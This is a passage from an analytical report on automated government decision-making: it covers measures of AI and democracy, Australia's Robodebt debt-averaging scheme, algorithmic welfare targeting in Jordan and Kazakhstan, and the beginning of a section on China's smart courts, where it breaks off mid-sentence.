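In their explanation, rulers and civil society groups can both use the technology, and who gains more depends on what each side can combine it with. They assume that rulers are more likely to have large sets of administrative data, such as tax and benefit records, and that AI makes those records more useful. Chu and colleagues prove in a formal model that if this is true, better AI lets rulers in authoritarian countries and fragile democracies tighten their control over civil society. The result depends on this assumption. "AI"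 here is also grouped with phones and the internet, which were probably much of what changed in the first half of the decade.

*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Chehoudi, 2025) reaches a similar result for 72 countries with national AI strategies. According to Kiss and Rosa-García, the study covers 2010 to 2023 and finds that more intense AI development lowered democracy scores, perhaps less so in parliamentary systems. The study uses a two-way fixed effects model, which compares each country with itself over time and removes changes that all countries share in a given year.

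Kiss and Rosa-García replaced the 2024 democracy scores with those from 2017, before the AI boom, and found much the same pattern. Recent AI is therefore unlikely to have created the whole correlation. The test doesn't rule out causes that already existed in 2017, such as a political culture that shapes both elections and attitudes to machines.

If causation runs both ways, comparing governments is also harder. A state that automates its welfare records may later find it easier to weaken its opponents, and will then appear in the data as an autocracy that favors automation. Separating the two effects requires knowing whether automation or autocracy came first in each country.

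### Why none of this measures delegation

Two countries could have equally good websites for housing benefit, but in one an official reads the online application and decides, while in the other software refuses it within a second and nobody looks at it. The UN index would have no basis for scoring them differently. UN DESA (2024), the UN department responsible, explains in its technical appendix that the data come partly from trained volunteers who review what governments put online, and a visitor to a website can't see who makes the decision. Stier adds that autocracies' good scores may be window-dressing. In the UN's 2014 data, Kazakhstan ranked above Germany and Sweden for e-participation, but that is weak evidence of how much Kazakhs could influence their government.

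In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan (2022) study which countries import AI products from the United States and China. They found that regime type didn't drive Chinese exports, and that more countries buy surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China. These findings are evidence against the view that China supplies autocracies while the United States supplies democracies. But imports are an imperfect measure of the adoption named in the title, because a police force may buy a system and hardly use it, and a ministry may write its own benefits software instead of importing it.

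Opinion surveys bear even less directly on the question. Someone who happily uses a chatbot for homework may not want software to decide on a disability pension. *Supporting the technocracy of artificial intelligence* describes a more direct survey, on whether people would support government led by AI, but it covers only Spain.

Surveys may also exaggerate the gap between regimes. Online panels tend to miss people without good internet access, who may be warier of AI and can be a large part of the population in a poor autocracy. And people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes if they aren't sure who will see their answers.

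Surveys of governments offer more direct evidence. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* (2026) draws on information from digital agencies, ministries and the officials who run information systems in 60 economies. Most governments said they use AI in some form, but 44 per cent of internal use was by individual officials for ad hoc tasks such as summarising a document, which is far from handing over a decision. The World Bank breaks down its published results by income, not by regime. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 officials in ten countries, including Saudi Arabia and Singapore, but it also covers officials' use of AI as a tool. The OECD's latest digital government index covers 36 members and 8 candidate countries, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, so it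 leaves out almost all the autocracies needed for a comparison.

### What a proper measure would record

A national score would be the wrong unit, because a country may automate all its speeding fines and none of its asylum cases. It would be better to take one type of decision at a time, such as refusals of housing benefit, and record for each country and year:

- how many decisions the agency made, and how many at each degree of delegation, from informing an official to deciding alone
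- whether the software followed fixed rules or had learned them from data
- how often officials changed the software's result, and how many minutes they had for each case
- how many people appealed, how many won, and whether the agency then corrected similar cases
- whether the software also logged what officials did, and who read the logs
- whether the staff could still decide cases if the system or its supplier disappeared for a month.

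The logs would help distinguish governments that want to control their officials from those that want to spend less on salaries. The last item would give a rough idea of how much a government depends on AI, which no index of websites or strategies captures.

The World Bank already surveys the officials who run such systems, so it could add several of these items to its next survey. But governments would still be reporting on themselves, and those with the most to hide would have the least reason to answer accurately. Researchers could check the answers against samples of case files or interview people whose applications failed. These checks are feasible in Germany but might be dangerous in China, so even a good measure would probably have its largest gaps in autocracies.

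## Australia's automated welfare debts

Most of the records that such a measure would need are already public for one automated system, known in Australia as Robodebt. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used it to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Many of the debts were wrong, and the government's method of calculating them was unlawful. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) sets out which officials knew about the problem, and when.

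### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt used no machine learning. The software compared two sets of records and applied a fixed rule when they disagreed.

One set of records held the income that people had declared each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The other came from the tax office and held what employers said they had paid each person, often as one total for the financial year. Australian law bases benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. A yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the software divided it evenly among all the fortnights in the period.

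Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and lives on benefits, with no earnings, for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. The table shows the effect on an invented, simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

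| A$ per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit paid | 0 | 600 |
| Income after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | no claim | 150 |
| False overpayment | 0 | 450 |

This person declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the scheme would calculate a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the 10 per cent penalty it could add.

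Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns a steady wage all year. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to name the financial year. In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. The two amounts differed in just over 95 per cent of cases, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result was a clear warning that averaging was unreliable.

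### The checks that the scheme removed

The department had matched tax and welfare data for years before Robodebt, but its staff treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required the employer to give more exact payment details. Staff sometimes averaged income, but usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular.

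Under Robodebt, a letter told the person to go online and explain the mismatch. If the person didn't reply, couldn't supply acceptable details, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software averaged that figure and raised a debt. Some people confirmed it because it was their correct income for the year and nobody had warned them that the department would average it.

This moved the burden of proof from the department to the people it said owed money. They had to disprove the debt using payslips that could be five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department also left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to force people to respond online, and its debt notices didn't explain how it had calculated the debt.

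Formally, the software decided a debt only if the person did not object. But about 60 per cent of the people in the department's 2015 pilots had not responded to its attempts to contact them, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaged figures. By 27 January 2017, this had happened to 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

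### The savings and the law

The government's main motive was to save money. In the May 2015 budget, it expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. It planned to review 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, this would have taken 43 years, so the savings depended on doing the reviews without staff.

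There was a reasonable case for checking more files, because some people do receive more than the law allows, and ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money. But staff had already reviewed the files from those years that were most likely to show overpayments, and the evidence before the Royal Commission showed very little welfare fraud. A lawful scheme could have used software to select files and then asked employers for exact dates, though it would have saved much less money.

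As the government extended the scheme to more years, the promised savings grew to A$4.77 billion. According to the summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and dismantle, a net loss of A$565 million. The online system worked so badly that the department running the scheme had to hire large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries.

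Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme existed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, received a brief stating that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the brief on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

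The Royal Commission concluded that senior officials knew that omitting the legal problem would mislead Cabinet. It also found that Morrison should have asked why the problem had disappeared, and that by not asking, he let Cabinet decide on misleading information. Morrison rejects this finding. The omission avoided an awkward debate, because the government would otherwise have had to ask Parliament to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them.

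### Four years of warnings

Some of the first warnings came from the department's own staff. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process couldn't gather the information needed to calculate a debt. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, who the Royal Commission found had failed to engage with her concerns.

**Press and complaints.** In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December and January, newspapers and social media carried many stories of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December to explain why averaging produced errors. There were also reports of a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission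 later heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. The department pointed out that about 80 per cent of its letters from the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. The true error rate was probably higher, because a debt that the software calculated by averaging was no evidence that the person owed anything.

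Tudge made some improvements, including a manual step before the system could use averaging. But the staff applied the same unlawful rule, so putting a person back into the process did little to make the debts accurate. The department still used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining the scheme in January 2017 and asked whether it was legal. The Department of Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice and sent a new opinion that averaging was lawful "as a last resort". When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, the department sent both, with the false explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical faults but did not question the scheme's legal basis, and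 ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a second report in 2019, but dropped it that March after the Department of Human Services objected that it might prejudice a court case.

People could also challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. On 8 March 2017, the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department complied and didn't appeal. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal and might have settled the question for everyone. By accepting each defeat instead, the department could keep using averaging in other cases. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

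In 2018, another ruling and an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, led the Department of Social Services to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August, the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department neither acted on the draft nor had it finalised, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

Madeleine Masterton, a welfare recipient, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019. Within days, the department began recalculating the debt, and it later reduced it to zero in the hope of ending the case. In March, government lawyers told the department that averaging had no legal basis and recommended asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. The department took five months to send the request. The Solicitor-General agreed with the lawyers on 24 September, but the minister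 didn't receive the opinion until 29 October.

By then, Deanna Amato had brought a second case with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and recipients began a class action the same day. Soon afterwards, the government settled Amato's case and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt.

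### Why it took so long

Before 2019, no check forced the departments to change the scheme. The Ombudsman relied on them for information and could only make recommendations. A tribunal ruling cancelled only the debt under appeal. Bad publicity embarrassed ministers, but it also let them look tough on welfare, which the Royal Commission described as easy populism. A court ruling was a greater threat to the scheme because it would apply to everyone, so the department tried hard to avoid one. But few people would pay a lawyer to fight a debt of a few thousand dollars in the Federal Court, especially if they couldn't tell how the department had calculated it.

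The scheme also became harder to stop over time. The government had already counted the savings in its budget, and officials who had assured the Ombudsman or a minister that the scheme was lawful would have had to explain why they hadn't sought independent advice earlier. Elections didn't end it either, since the governing coalition won again in May 2019, more than two years after newspapers had covered the scandal heavily. Robodebt therefore fits the prediction that democracies delegate readily when the people at risk have little political influence, although the group at risk was large, at hundreds of thousands of people.

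The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits. It used a self-learning risk model that took nationality into account to choose some of them for checks. Courts upheld the harsh repayment rules for years before the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### Counting and repaying the debts

Published figures for Robodebt vary because they count different things. The figure of 866,857 planned reviews is a count of mismatches, and one person could have several. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and sought almost A$752 million in repayments from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission reports refunds of A$746 million to 381,000 people and write-offs of A$1.751 billion.

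The write-offs probably include the refunds, since the write-offs alone roughly equal the Senate committee's total for all the debts. If so, people had paid about A$750 million, and the government cancelled another A$1 billion that they had not yet paid. In his statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese referred to "more than 500,000 victims" but did not explain the figure. It may include people who received a demand but proved that they owed nothing.

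The government announced the refunds in 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of the class action. It settled the rest in November, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, or about A$280 each for 400,000 people.

In September 2024, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, the recipients' law firm appealed against that settlement. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new one that requires the government to pay an additional A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The law firm expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who choose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, almost twelve years after the mass mailing began. With legal and administrative costs, the new settlement raises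 the scheme's net cost to more than A$1 billion.

Albanese's Labor Party, which won power in 2022, had promised the Royal Commission in its election campaign. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found that two of them, both former senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its release *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (11 March 2026), Mark Withnell intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials during the preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison, who wrote in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the investigation had also cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

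Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face trial over these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions from the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence is too weak to refer either of them to prosecutors. As far as the money is concerned, the case fits fairly well with the prediction that democracies correct errors more openly and more fully. But taxpayers and a later government bore most of the cost, rather than the people who chose the scheme.

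### Automated decisions since Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under it, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

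More than three years later, Australia still has no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department received over 40 submissions to a public consultation, according to its page on *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026, ministers again promised to develop one in a joint statement on *AI Consumer safety priorities*. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations under the Privacy Act to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to the privacy regulator's *ADM Issues Paper* (OAIC, 2026).

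Meanwhile, agencies have continued to automate. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter by a Senate committee, sets out the usual argument that software can make decisions more efficient, accurate and consistent, and free up staff time. The argument is strong for routine payments. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, would need many staff to examine every claim by hand.

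Parliament passed a bill in August 2026 that allows more automation in the NDIS. The government describes its purpose as letting computers do "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments", while the Parliamentary Library's digest of the bill (2026) uses the broader phrase "automated administrative decision-making". An amendment requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Seven days leaves little time to test or challenge a system.

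Other late changes address failures seen in Robodebt. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists Senate amendments that require the agency to tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law*, a guide from the NDIS provider Plan Partners, adds that people can have a person review decisions that automated systems helped to make, though the department's list doesn't mention this. Ability News' *The end of the NDIS* reports that Senator David Pocock argued the automation provisions were still unacceptable despite the changes.

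For most of a year, an algorithm set the level of home support for older Australians, and staff couldn't override it even when they thought the result was wrong. The government changed this after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, but staff can now override only results that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The employment department planned to resume some automated penalties for welfare recipients in late October 2026, after suspending them for more than two years because of IT errors and failures to follow the law. It promised IT changes and better training, but advocates told Brookes (*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, 2026) that it hadn't shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

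Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they use them, give people a fast review, and let officials oversee and override high-risk ones. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, Chaney said in a speech that automation, done well, can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people alone, and leave officials more time for complex cases. As an independent, she needs the government's votes to pass the bill.

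Disclosure is probably the part of the bill that would have helped most against Robodebt, because anyone who saw the averaging rule in writing could have worked out the error by hand. A right to review would have added less, because Robodebt's victims already had one. Some of them won their reviews, but the department kept using averaging against everyone else. To prevent that, the law would also have to require an agency that loses a case to correct all similar ones.

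## Algorithmic welfare targeting in Jordan and Kazakhstan

Jordan and Kazakhstan both use formulas to decide who is poor enough for help. Such formulas often have dozens of inputs, and a family that gets nothing can't easily tell which of them counted against it. Australia's automated welfare debts, by contrast, came from a single rule that anyone with payslips could check on paper. If the legal limits that V-Dem measures make governments careful, Jordan should be more careful than Kazakhstan.

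### How Jordan ranks its poor

Jordan's Takaful programme pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars (US$56 to $192) a month. The National Aid Fund (NAF), a government agency, has run it since May 2019. Much of the independent evidence comes from Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which describes a two-stage process for selecting recipients.

NAF first filters applicants. They must be Jordanian citizens, the head of the household can't work for the state or the army, and the household must be below the official poverty line. NAF checks these conditions in the National Unified Registry, which links data from 37 government agencies.

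It then ranks the families that pass. Many of them work informally, so no database holds their income. NAF estimates it from things that are easier to observe, such as family size, housing, livestock, and water and electricity use, a method known as a proxy means test. In 2023 the formula had 57 indicators, each with its own weight. NAF accepts families in order, starting with the poorest, until the places run out. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so even a perfect ranking would have left out about 70 per cent of them.

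A family that owns a car less than five years old is excluded from aid, as is one that owns a business worth 3,000 dinars or more. An older car only raises the family's estimated income, but that can be enough to lose it the aid. Suppose three families compete for two places, and the formula estimates their incomes at 48, 55 and 60 dinars a person. The first two get the money. If the second family also owns an old pickup that adds 8 dinars to its estimate, it moves to 63 and the third family takes its place. NAF points out that no other indicator excludes a family by itself. Near the cut-off, though, any of the 57 indicators can decide whether a family gets aid.

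It isn't clear whether Takaful uses machine learning, and a weighted ranking can be produced without AI. Two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute read the government's technical description for Human Rights Watch and couldn't tell what kind of algorithm Takaful used, or whether people had set the weights or software had learned them from data.

### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 36 of them with people who had applied for Takaful. It also read World Bank documents and posts in two Facebook groups, and presented its findings to NAF and the Bank.

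In Burbaita, a very poor village in southern Jordan, people use old cars to fetch water. Some had registered their cars in other people's names, and one community activist had six or seven registered to him. Official records can therefore be wrong because the formula gives people a reason to misstate who owns a car, and this problem has little to do with repression.

The application form causes another error. NAF found that many applicants declared no income but high expenses, so it stopped accepting expenses more than about 20 per cent above income. Applicants said the form rejected any expenses above income. Ten had overstated their income or understated their expenses so that the form would accept their application. The formula uses the declared income whenever it is higher than its own estimate, so an overstated income can make a family look too rich for aid.

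Some of the unfairness comes from Jordan's citizenship law. The formula counts only Jordanian family members, and Jordanian women usually can't pass their citizenship to children they have with a foreign husband. So a woman with a Syrian husband and three children counts as a household of one.

These interviews are good evidence of how errors arise, but not of how common they are. Several people only suspected that a car or a shop had cost them the money, because nobody had told them why. NAF says that about a quarter of recipients own cars.

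The World Bank replied that Takaful was among Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes, and that technology could not replace contact between institutions and people. NAF defended the 57 indicators as a way to measure several dimensions of poverty. It refused to publish the full list or the weights, which it described as "constantly changing". The details above date from June 2023, so the formula may be different in 2026.

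NAF had already stopped using the ranking to set the size of payments, after people complained that this was arbitrary and confusing. Since 2021, the amount has depended on family size and on circumstances such as disability or old age.

### What the lender contributed

World Bank money was important from the start, with US$2.46 million going into the National Unified Registry, which Jordan created in 2013. Two loans in 2018 and 2019, totaling US$2 billion, supported economic reforms that removed fuel subsidies and raised the sales tax. The reforms drew widespread protests. The loans set aside US$200 million for better social assistance to soften the price rises, and Takaful was one result. The aims of a later pandemic project included better poverty targeting and monthly rechecks of families.

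The Bank also helped with the formula. According to the Jordanian government, Bank staff simulated the method on household survey data and found that it estimated poverty well. In 2023 they were working with NAF to refine it.

But Jordan had used poverty targeting since 2004, and NAF adjusted the indicators itself. Most plausibly, the World Bank made this kind of system affordable and attractive, while NAF kept control of the weights. This arrangement also spreads the blame, because NAF can point to the Bank's approval, and a family with a complaint about the formula has no vote at the Bank.

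The officials who lose the most influence are probably those who could once get a family onto the list. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2022 World Bank report saying that many finance and planning ministries value such formulas for "preventing patronage politics". This is a concern about agency loss, but the Bank was describing ministries in general, not only those in autocracies. NAF staff still visit homes to verify applicants' details, so they keep some influence over what goes into the formula.

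### Kazakhstan's Digital Family Card

Kazakhstan's Digital Family Card is a computer profile of every family in the country. The pilot began on 1 September 2022 on the president's instructions, according to gov.kz's *Digital Family card*. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Launches Digital Family Map for Social Support* reports that the national launch followed on 1 January 2023. By October 2026 the card covered 20.6 million people in 6.2 million families, according to a labour ministry statement that the news site Nomad reprinted.

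Under the older procedure, according to Bazhayeva (2024), a person seeking targeted social assistance took 24 documents to a one-stop shop, and the case then went through the mayor's office and the labour ministry. An answer took at least 18 days, plus up to 30 business days if documents were missing. With the Digital Family Card, software finds families who seem to qualify and texts them an offer of help. From January to early October 2024, 447,800 people received these messages and 195,600 received a benefit without applying, according to the official release *In 2024, the Digital Family Card helped more than 195 thousand people* (2024).

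Clerks and mayors' staff therefore lose the power to delay or turn away a family at the counter. Officials may still check cases internally. eGov.kz's *Targeted social assistance available to citizens in proactive format* allows 15 working days for a decision, which would be a long time for software alone.

Kazakhstan's government says its aims include less contact with officials and more transparency in how it distributes support. Both could reduce bribery, but corruption isn't among the four goals listed in Global CIO's *Digital Family card*, a project page for the state company that built the system. The card may also help the central government monitor local officials. It can score families down to village level, according to UNDP's *Digitalisation for sustainable development and social well-being of society*, so a minister can look up poverty in a district without asking the governor.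 It is unclear whether ministers use it to judge governors.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) helped develop the scoring. ITU's *Digital Family Card*, a page by the UN's telecommunications agency, traces it to the Alkire–Foster method, which counts how many kinds of hardship a family has. In a simplified version with four equally weighted indicators (housing, work, debt and health), each hardship adds 0.25 to a family's score, and a family counts as poor at 0.5 or above. A family whose only hardship is debt scores 0.25, so it doesn't count as poor however large the debt is.

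The real card has many more indicators, over 100 according to ITU and 59 by the ministry's current count. Each month the ministry uses them to place every family in one of five levels, from A (high welfare) to E (economically and socially vulnerable). Markers of level A include an income of more than 350,000 tenge a person (about US$770), several large homes, commercial property and luxury cars. No single marker is supposed to determine a family's level.

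### From offering benefits to withdrawing them

The card started as a way to find people who were missing out, but it is now also becoming a way to stop payments. An earlier labour minister announced that well-off large families would lose some extras, such as one-time holiday payments, according to Tengrinews' *State will stop supporting some large families in Kazakhstan*. In October 2026, Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov approved a decree that ties several state benefits to the card from 1 January 2027, as reported by Radio Azattyq, the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The benefits will end for levels A and B, which contain more than half a million people, according to a deputy prime minister.

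On 18 October the labour ministry announced an online calculator that let anyone see their family's provisional level. Tastanova reported in the newspaper *Vremya* that it put people who were far from rich in A or B, days after the minister had promised the reform would spare the middle class. Others complained on social media that the calculator took too little account of mortgages, disability or the cost of a large family. By the evening of 19 October, only people already receiving benefits could open it, according to the Atyrau newspaper *Ak Zhaiyk*.

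The ministry explained the system more fully in November, as Gani reported in *Vremya*. Banks will send the card broad ranges for balances and some kinds of spending, and the system will use the bottom of each range. An only home or an everyday car won't disqualify a family, and cars over 20 years old won't count at all. (One man in Burbaita who failed to qualify for Takaful had a 40-year-old car.) The system will also take into account mortgages and long-overdue loans. Disability and survivors' benefits will remain open to everyone who qualifies, whatever their wealth.

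It's hard to say how much of this was a concession, because the ministry had already listed loans and arrears among its indicators on 12 October, before the calculator appeared. The clearest change after the complaints was that fewer people could see their level.

### Appeals, courts and parliaments

Families in Jordan can appeal online to the National Aid Fund (NAF). A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Fatima, the widow of an Egyptian, appealed after NAF refused her aid. NAF confirmed its decision without giving a reason, so she had nothing specific to dispute.

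In Kazakhstan, a family can ask the regional social protection department or the local employment office to check its data. If staff find a mistake, they trace it to the source database, and the next monthly calculation corrects the family's level without a new application. This works better than Jordan's remedy when, for example, the records still list a car the family sold years ago. It helps much less when the data are correct but the family thinks its debts should count for more.

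No court in either country is known to have ruled on the formula. Jordan's parliament was considering a data protection bill in 2023 that would have put a minister in charge of the supervisory board and given the security agencies seats on it. Kazakhstan's Social Code names the card as a tool of social policy, but the government set the new limits on benefits by decree. In a November 2026 exchange about expanding the card's use, Bektenov replied to a member of parliament that it would next be used to assess how much help elderly people need, according to Basenova's report for 365info.kz.

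### Money, capacity or regime type?

Autocracy may have little to do with algorithmic welfare targeting. Poor governments have to ration aid, and the World Bank lends money for software that does it. Human Rights Watch notes that the number of countries with social registries rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022. Eight of the Bank's ten borrowers in the Middle East and North Africa took loans for registries or related targeting systems. The eight include Tunisia, whose 2019 project involved machine learning. Freedom House rated Tunisia Free at the time. According to CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University, the Bank has also supported Bolsa Família, Brazil's large programme for poorer families, since 2003. Colombia, another democracy, has scored households for social programmes since the 1990s.

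This objection is largely right for Jordan, which had a budget that covered 120,000 families and a lender that favoured ranking them. Human Rights Watch would prefer universal benefits for children, disabled people and the old, which one consultancy estimated would cost just under 1 per cent of GDP in the first year and over 2 per cent by 2035. Democracies also argue about whether they can afford such benefits.

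The objection explains less about Kazakhstan. The country exports oil and has some of the world's highest-rated digital services, and linking more than 30 state databases takes a capable government. UN agencies advised on the card, but the president ordered it. Spending less on wealthy families is still a sufficient motive, and an elected government could have it too.

Regime type seems to matter more for how far and how fast the system spread. Jordan assesses only people who apply for aid, whereas Kazakhstan scores everyone and went from a pilot to a national system in four months. Regime type may also affect what happens afterwards. Poland sorted unemployed people with a system that classed single mothers as the least employable. In 2018 its constitutional court found the programme unconstitutional, and the government said it would end it (Recanati 2024, *Automated Decision-Making in Government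 and the Risk to Democratic Norms*). Nothing similar has happened in Jordan, despite its better score for legal limits.

Kazakhstan's reaction to the calculator suggests that a group's political influence matters in autocracies too. Kazakhstan responded to middle-class complaints within a day or so, while Jordan's poorest families had less bargaining power.

### What the lack of a scandal means

Neither country has had a scandal on the scale of Australia's. This may be because their systems have done less harm, or because nobody could document the harm.

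Some criticism does get out. NAF's leaders met Human Rights Watch, and Kazakh newspapers covered the anger over the calculator. But people who depend on aid have reasons to keep quiet. The digital rights group Access Now reported that Jordan's government used telecom data to discourage protests in 2018, and an Access Now manager warned that the state could deny aid to protesters in reprisal, though no such case is known in Takaful.

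Kazakhstan's text messages also make wrongful exclusion very hard to notice. A family that wrongly receives no offer may not know that it qualified, and has no refusal letter to appeal against or show to a journalist. The number of people on targeted assistance fell by about 22 per cent in a year, to roughly 163,000 in early 2026. Euronews (2026) attributes the fall to higher incomes and more precise targeting, but wrongful exclusion would also lower the number. Researchers could check for it by visiting a random sample of poor families who receive nothing. From January 2027, some mistakes should become easier to notice, because families will lose money they were already getting.

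## Artificial intelligence in China's courts

Much of the software in China's courts monitors judges, whereas the software in Jordan and Kazakhstan assesses families who need money. China's courts also use digital systems for other purposes, including a national list of people who ignore court judgments. But the systems that track cases from filing to ruling show most clearly what the party leadership wants from automation, because court officials have described them at length for other officials.

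The Chinese judiciary's "smart courts" programme took shape in 2016, though a district court in Shandong province had used sentencing software since 2006, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025). The programme now ranges from scanned files and deadline reminders, which need no AI, to language models that draft judgments.

### Routine cases and sensitive ones

Chinese courts settle ordinary disputes according to law, and they are also supposed to protect social stability and carry out central policy (Papagianneas 2023, *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*). Most cases are routine, and the leadership wants every court to apply the law to them in the same way. Inconsistent rulings damage the courts' credibility, and people who lose may petition or protest, which has sometimes pushed courts into changing their decisions. In a few cases, such as a wage dispute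 involving hundreds of workers, the leadership wants to be able to step in.

Court leaders (the president and vice-presidents of a court and the heads of its divisions) used to check rulings by hand, and a judge's ruling wasn't valid until a leader had signed it. This allowed leaders to change politically awkward rulings, but it also led to widespread corruption. A 2015 reform stopped leaders from signing off on cases they hadn't heard, required them to record any intervention, and made judges responsible for life for the quality of their rulings. Papagianneas cites research that found the reform gave judges much more independence and left fewer opportunities for corruption.

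The reform also made leaders nervous. They still had a duty to supervise sensitive cases, but many became reluctant to do so in case it counted as illegal interference. They worried that rulings were becoming less consistent and that they were losing control of the cases that mattered most to the party. National rules list four types of case that leaders should still supervise:

- group disputes that may affect social stability
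- difficult cases with a significant impact on society
- cases in which the ruling may conflict with an earlier one by the same court or a higher court
- cases in which someone has reported the judge for misconduct.

In 2021 the Supreme People's Court set out what court leaders may do when supervising four types of case. They may ask for progress reports, read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider, or refer the case to a meeting of judges, a committee or a higher court. The rules also allow other "necessary" measures and let leaders supervise other cases where necessary, so leaders keep a good deal of freedom.

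But leaders first have to find these cases among the routine ones. In Jiangxi province, court staff had reported sensitive cases largely at their own discretion, and leaders heard about some too late.

### How the platforms flag a case

Papagianneas examines two platforms that official reports present as models for other courts. The simpler one comes from the intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, and works roughly as follows:

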